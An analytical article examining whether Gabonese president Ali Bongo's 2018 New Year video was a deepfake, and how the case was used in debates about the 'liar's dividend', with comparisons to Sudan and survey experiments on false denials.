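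The four signs are not independent, since one stroke can affect both the mouth and the voice, and one prompter can both fix the gaze and slow the blinking. If they were independent, and each were twice as common in fakes as in genuine videos, as in the second case, together they would be 16 times as common in fakes. That would bring the probability of a fake back up to 46%. The combined evidence is weaker than that because, once a viewer knows that the speaker is a stroke patient reading a text, the second, third and fourth signs add much less than the first.

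### What the experts found

The first expert opinions appeared in Mother Jones in March 2019, and they conflicted. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics then at Dartmouth College, said that "something doesn't look right". He had watched several other videos of Bongo and found that neither the speech patterns nor the appearance matched, but he said he could not make a definitive assessment. Deeptrace, the detection company, did not believe the video was a deepfake but also said it could not be definitive. The magazine did not report how Deeptrace reached its view.

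Farid's comparison has a serious flaw if the other videos were from before Bongo's stroke in October 2018, as most footage of him was. A stroke can change a person's face and speech, so a genuine video made two months later could easily fail the comparison. Any software trained on his earlier speeches to recognize how he moved and spoke would have the same problem. A fairer test would use footage from after the stroke, but there was very little of it in March 2019.

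Deeptrace made a firmer statement in its September 2019 survey, in which Ajder and colleagues wrote that later forensic analysis "did not find signs that the video had been manipulated". They did not name the analyst or describe the method, but they said Deeptrace had provided technical consultation on the case. The analysis may therefore be the same work behind the company's March opinion, so counting it as a second examination would be unsafe. Still, a company that sells deepfake detection gains more from finding deepfakes than from ruling them out, which makes its negative result somewhat more credible.

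MIT's summary of the case says that forensic analysis had not shown the video to be a deepfake, and that Bongo's appearance was most likely the result of "makeup, poor health, and cosmetic surgery". The summary cites only two articles, one in *Mother Jones* and Sarah Cahlan's *How Misinformation Helped Spark a Coup in Gabon*, published in *The Washington Post* in February 2020. The *Mother Jones* article mentions neither make-up nor surgery, so that explanation probably comes from Cahlan's. MIT does not say who analysed the video, what the test results were or whether a doctor gave the opinion about Bongo's health.

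MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* says that forensic analysis "never found anything altered or manipulated". ADF Magazine's *Concern grows as deepfakes spread misinformation* (2023) says that independent analysts considered the video "likely authentic", a more positive conclusion. Like the earlier accounts, neither gives enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests or judge how many fakes they would have missed. Still, every finding reported after Farid's first impression points towards a genuine recording.

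### Bongo's later appearances

Bongo's later appearances provide evidence independent of the New Year video. Modern Ghana reports that official images of his first cabinet meeting after his return to Gabon showed him leaning on a cane as he talked with ministers. On 8 June 2019 he gave another recorded television speech. On 16 August he attended half-hour ceremonies honouring the country's first president, where he walked with a cane and an aide helped him up several steps.

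These appearances rule out the most dramatic reason for a forgery, that Bongo was already dead in December 2018. They also show lasting physical damage that would explain a stiff and slurred address. But they don't prove that he recorded it. In principle, he could have been too ill to speak in December and recovered enough by August to climb a few steps.

The claim that a double permanently replaced Bongo is much harder to reconcile with later events. During the 2023 election campaign, Bongo told L'Union (2023) that he had gone out every day to meet thousands of people, across all nine provinces. He was promoting himself as a candidate, but people could see for themselves whether he turned up. The officers who overthrew and detained him days later had a strong motive to expose a fraud. They alleged forged signatures, but are not known to have claimed that he was a double or that the New Year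 address was fake.

Bongo gave his account in an interview with the news site Info241, published on 22 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Ali Bongo brise le silence* (2026), he said he had continued to carry out his duties after the stroke and had never hidden his illness from the Gabonese people. He insisted that he, not his wife or son, had still made the presidential decisions. Cameroun24's *Ali Bongo face au Gabon* reports the same denial.

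The interview is poor evidence about the video. Bongo was defending his record and his family, and his remarks about the stroke concerned who had governed. Even a genuine video of a two-minute speech would not settle that question. His claim to have hidden nothing is hard to accept because his own spokesman had denied the stroke.

Gabonactu's *Présidence du PDG* (2026) reports that Bongo also issued broadcast statements in September and October 2026, during a dispute over his party's leadership. By then, synthetic video was so convincing that a recording was weaker evidence of a speaker's identity than it would have been in 2018. Ministers, voters and finally his captors had dealt with him in person over the years, which is much better evidence that the man was Bongo.

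### How strong the case for a genuine recording is

A test that finds no manipulation does not prove a video authentic, because it may have missed something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forensic test passes 30% of fakes and 90% of genuine videos. If the probability of a fake was about 10% before the test, a pass lowers it to about 4%. A test that missed more fakes would lower it less, and the accounts of the Bongo tests do not give these rates.

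Proof would require other evidence, such as the original camera files, including the footage the editor cut, and testimony from the people who were in the room in Rabat. Independent doctors could also have examined Bongo at the time, as opposition leaders asked. Without such evidence, the case for authenticity depends on how well the known facts fit together.

The evidence fits a genuine recording very well. Bongo had had a stroke, and the man on screen showed the effects of one, including in parts of the body that a face swap does not alter. He blinked at a normal rate for someone reading, and the real Bongo later appeared in public with similar impairments. The video also made Bongo look ill, and faking it would have required a double who could imitate a partly paralysed president, a convincing voice and several years of silence from everyone involved.

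A full face swap is therefore very unlikely. Julie Owono of Internet Without Borders suspected a change to the recording. A small alteration like that is harder to rule out, because it is unclear from the published findings whether anyone examined the sound separately. But there is no evidence of such a change, and a few cuts between takes would explain an uneven delivery.

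## How the case entered the argument about the liar's dividend, 2019 to 2026

The doubts about Bongo's video became known outside Gabon because they seemed to illustrate the liar's dividend, an idea that lawyers and disinformation researchers had just begun to discuss.

### Chesney and Citron's argument

The idea of the "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, an article by two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019). They gave this name to the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake, which works because the public knows that fakes exist. Most of the article is about a different problem, people believing in things that never happened.

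In Chesney and Citron's scenario, a genuine recording shows someone saying or doing something damaging. The accused could forge a second recording that contradicts the first, but Chesney and Citron call this a high-risk strategy because somebody may expose the forgery. Calling the genuine recording a deepfake is easier and requires no software.

A liar can dismiss a real recording as fake only to people who think a convincing fake is possible. Warnings about deepfakes make the public more suspicious of real recordings too, so the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public".

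The liar gains by escaping accountability. Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to gain more broadly, because when people stop trusting what they see and hear, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent. They also pointed to motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's beliefs. People who dislike what a recording shows can use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse to reject it. This part of the argument is the most relevant to Gabon, because people inclined to doubt a recording can reject it even if no one is lying about it.

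Chesney and Citron illustrated the dividend with an imagined accusation, so there was room for a real example.

### How Gabon became the example

In March 2019, Mother Jones presented Bongo's address as a sign of "a future where you can't believe your eyes". The experts it interviewed could not determine whether the video was fake, but two of them argued that this hardly mattered. Aviv Ovadya, then at the University of Michigan, said the uncertainty was harmful in itself, because news organisations had to spend time examining such videos and societies had to argue about them. Hany Farid said that a video could be used to cast doubt whether or not it was fake. He also said that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had asked him to analyse videos that seemed to show them in compromising sexual situations. Those requests were closer to Chesney and Citron's scenario than Bongo's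 speech was, because the politicians appeared in the videos and had an interest in discrediting them.

In September, Ajder and colleagues called Gabon one of two "landmark cases" in their survey for Deeptrace. The other was a sex tape that allegedly showed Azmin Ali, Malaysia's economic affairs minister, with a male aide of a rival minister. Sex between men is illegal in Malaysia. The aide said the video was real, while Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, said it was a deepfake meant to ruin him. Experts found no sign of manipulation. If the tape was genuine, Azmin's denial was an example of the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron had predicted.

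The survey's foreword called the two cases possibly the most powerful indications of how deepfakes were already destabilising politics, although nobody had found a deepfake in either video. Its conclusion was more precise, attributing the damage to awareness of deepfakes. Pairing the cases also hid a large difference. In Malaysia the man allegedly shown in the video called it fake, but in Gabon Bongo's opponents did.

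MIT Technology Review covered the survey in October and made the strongest claim so far, that "the mere idea of deepfakes" had been enough to make a precarious situation unravel faster. In the same article, Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people film human rights abuses, warned that "It's a deepfake" gave the powerful another weapon against people trying to expose them. Brazilian activists already feared that their videos of police killings would no longer be enough to start an investigation. Gregory's warning is close to Chesney and Citron's argument, but in Gabon, the article's opening example, people without power made the deepfake claim against a president.

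These three accounts are not independent. Mother Jones heard of the controversy from Julie Owono's organisation, Internet Without Borders, Deeptrace's case study cites Mother Jones, and MIT Technology Review was reporting on Deeptrace's survey. So their agreement adds little evidence that the idea of deepfakes led anyone to act.

### How the story changed

The first change was a small one in wording. The soldiers had said that the address reinforced doubts about Bongo's fitness for office. Mother Jones wrote that they had cited "the video's oddness" as proof that something was wrong with him, and Ajder and colleagues wrote of its "odd appearance". Both phrases could describe a sick man, but in an article about deepfakes, a reader will probably take "odd" to mean that something was wrong with the footage.

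Later accounts stated outright what the word "odd" had only suggested. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) quotes another author's claim that "the military" thought the video was fake and that the president later vouched for it. But the plotters were a handful of soldiers, and the army's general staff opposed them. The plotters' statement treated the speech as genuine. The nearest known equivalent to the president vouching for the video is his spokesman's remark in March 2019 that Bongo had no body double.

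*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, correctly presents Gabon as a case of people disbelieving a real video. But it reports "a military coup in 2018". The presidency released the video on 31 December 2018, so a coup that year would have had to begin within hours of the address. The review also says that the plotters called the video a deepfake and said Bongo was too ill to govern or even dead, but only the part about illness matches the plotters' statement.

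ADF Magazine wrote that a suspected deepfake "nearly toppled the government", which overstates the threat from a few soldiers who held a radio station for a morning. Gizmodo's *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon* says that critics were talking of body doubles before the New Year address. People may have been saying this in the street, but the earliest dated reports of the rumour are from March 2019. MIT was more careful, saying that the soldiers sensed an opportunity during a period of instability. This is also a guess about their motives, but it doesn't require them to have believed the video was a deepfake.

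The claim has also appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, one of the leading journals in political science. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) write in *The Liar’s Dividend* that an allegation of a deepfake "helped to spur" the coup attempt. Their experiments do not depend on this claim, but readers who find it in such a journal have good reason to think someone has established it.

Nearly all of these mistakes make deepfakes seem more important than they were. They leave out the stroke, the government's false statements and the older grievances, so the link between the video and the coup attempt seems more direct.

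### Does the term fit?

*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) lists Bongo's address among real videos that people have called deepfakes "as a cover-up or deflection from political issues". It correctly says that his opponents made the claim, but they had nothing to cover up, since they were not in the video and it did not accuse them of anything.

In the standard case, someone denies a recording that harms them. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies this to the International Criminal Court. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order may say that someone cloned his voice, or a state may say that footage of mistreated detainees is fabricated. Such a claim can be useful even if the judges reject it, because it delays the trial and forces both sides to pay for experts. Bongo's own government, by contrast, had released his recording to help him, and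 it hurt him each time a viewer rejected it.

"Perceived deepfake", a term from Mohamed's (2025) study of Sudan, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, better describes what happened. Mohamed uses it for cases where members of the public reject genuine material because they believe it is AI-made, as distinct from cases where politicians falsely call a recording AI-made. Sudan, where the army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, has examples of both.

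The politician was Mubarak Ardol. In the summer of 2023, a recording leaked in which Ardol and two others gave controversial views on the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol said that rivals had made it with AI, but investigations showed that it was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's denial on X and found that 91.4% distrusted the denial and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too complicated for AI, with overlapping voices and private jokes in local slang. These comments are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they don't suggest that Ardol gained a liar's dividend.

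The perceived deepfake concerned Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who commands the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and that AI had produced every later sign of life. Other versions involved a twin or a humanoid robot. Detection software contradicted the deepfake claim. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, published a survey in 2025 in which 378 respondents had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

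The rumour of Hemedti's death in Sudan is the closest parallel to Gabon. In both countries, enemies of an absent leader rejected recordings that showed he was alive. Many Sudanese also had a reason to want the rumour to be true, and a third of the people Beam Reports surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy. People who hated Hemedti could reject the recordings without examining them for signs of manipulation.

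Ardol's denial also connects the two Sudanese cases. He remarked that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", which Mohamed reads as a reference to Hemedti. On that reading, a rumour that many people believed gave a politician an argument for dismissing a real recording.

That connection is a good reason to keep the broader use of "liar's dividend". Public knowledge of deepfakes makes the doubt credible whether the doubter is a guilty politician or an angry citizen, and each successful dismissal makes the next one easier. Chesney and Citron themselves included motivated listeners in their account. Some of Bongo's critics may even have been lying. The activists whom Adler followed for Radiolab used uncertainty deliberately, and any of them who thought the video was genuine but called it fake was taking advantage of that public knowledge, as Ardol tried to.

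But the term is misleading and rather unfair when applied to everyone who doubted the video, because it suggests that they were dodging the truth. They mainly suspected that the government was hiding how ill the president was, and it had been. They wanted accountability, which the liar in Chesney and Citron's argument is trying to escape.

The broader use also overstates AI's role in the disbelief. Owono, who did more than anyone to publicise the deepfake question, told The Ballot that there was "a lot of secrecy" and that the government did nothing when it could have provided health records. Deepfakes played no part when Nigerians decided that Buhari was an impostor. Mohamed classified 106 comments on X about a recording of Sudan's army chief that appeared in March 2024 and really was made with AI. Of these, 82.1% distrusted the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned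 AI, while more than a third concerned the person who had posted it. People were judging the source, which in Gabon was a government that had already denied that Bongo had suffered a stroke.

Better forensic tools and penalties for false denials might deter someone like Ardol, but they would have done little for Bongo, whose critics needed a believable account of his health more than a forensic analysis of his blinking in the video.

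The Gabonese episode that best matches Chesney and Citron's pattern came two months before the video, when Bongo's spokesman warned against "fake news" and then denied the stroke. The spokesman was using the public's fear of false stories to discredit a true one, although that story was in text and involved no deepfake.

### What the experiments found

Schiff and colleagues tested whether such denials help the politicians who make them. They ran five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of it.

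In four of the experiments, participants were then randomly assigned to see either no response from the politician or a false denial written by the researchers. The denial either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

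The table shows the gain in that score compared with silence. The gain is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues follow a convention in political psychology that counts 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Scandal and type of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
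| Text, "my opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "hard to know what is true" | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Video, "my opponents are behind this" | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the February 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read only the story opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. The liar's dividend therefore exists, but mostly for written reports. Although deepfakes inspired the idea, calling a video a deepfake did not help the politician in three of the four tests.

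The exception came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the earlier experiment. Either change could explain the gain, as could differences between the two samples. The comparison between text and video is also slightly uneven, because in the text version the politician only had to deny the story, while in the video version he had to claim that someone had made a deepfake.

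It is less clear that the modern information environment adds much to ordinary lying. In one experiment, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its advantage over a plain "I didn't say that" was too small to distinguish from chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it was in the past. They also found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

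These experiments don't measure what happened in Gabon. Participants heard the denial from the person in the recording, and the researchers asked whether they still supported that person. In Gabon, third parties raised the doubt, and the question was whether a president was alive, fit or really present. The American politicians in the short clips also showed no signs of a stroke, unlike Bongo. The experiments ended in 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available.

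They do weaken the popular explanation that the mere idea of deepfakes is enough to make people reject a video. Most Americans had heard of deepfakes, yet the claim usually failed to persuade them. The Gabonese who rejected Bongo's address probably had other reasons, such as his appearance and the government's record, and "deepfake" gave them a name for a suspicion they already had. A direct test would show people a genuine speech by a sick leader and randomly vary whether an opponent calls it a deepfake and whether the leader's government has recently lied about his health.

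### What convincing fakes change

Doubting a proof-of-life video is more reasonable in 2026 than it was in 2018, and Bayes' rule, written here with odds instead of probabilities, shows why. For a viewer who wonders whether a leader is alive:

odds after the video = odds before × P(video | alive) ÷ P(video | dead)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government whose leader is alive would release a convincing video 90% of the time. In 2018, a good fake needed a body double, an impersonator and technical skill, so suppose a government whose leader had died would manage one only 1% of the time. The video then multiplies the odds that he is alive by 90. A loyal viewer who was already 95% sure becomes almost certain, and an opponent who gave him a 20% chance of being alive moves to about 96%, so the two nearly agree.

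If forgery became so easy that the government of a dead leader would release a convincing fake 45% of the time, the same video would only double the odds that the leader is alive. The loyal viewer's confidence would rise from 95% to about 97%, and the opponent's from 20% to 33%. The opponent would still think the leader is probably dead, without having made a mistake in reasoning.

Even then, the video is weak evidence that he is alive, so it shouldn't make anyone more confident that he is dead. Hemedti's enemies could reasonably give his videos little weight, but not treat each new one as further proof of a cover-up. The best fakes no longer have stiff faces or blink too rarely, so awkwardness like Bongo's now points more to illness or nerves than to a deepfake.
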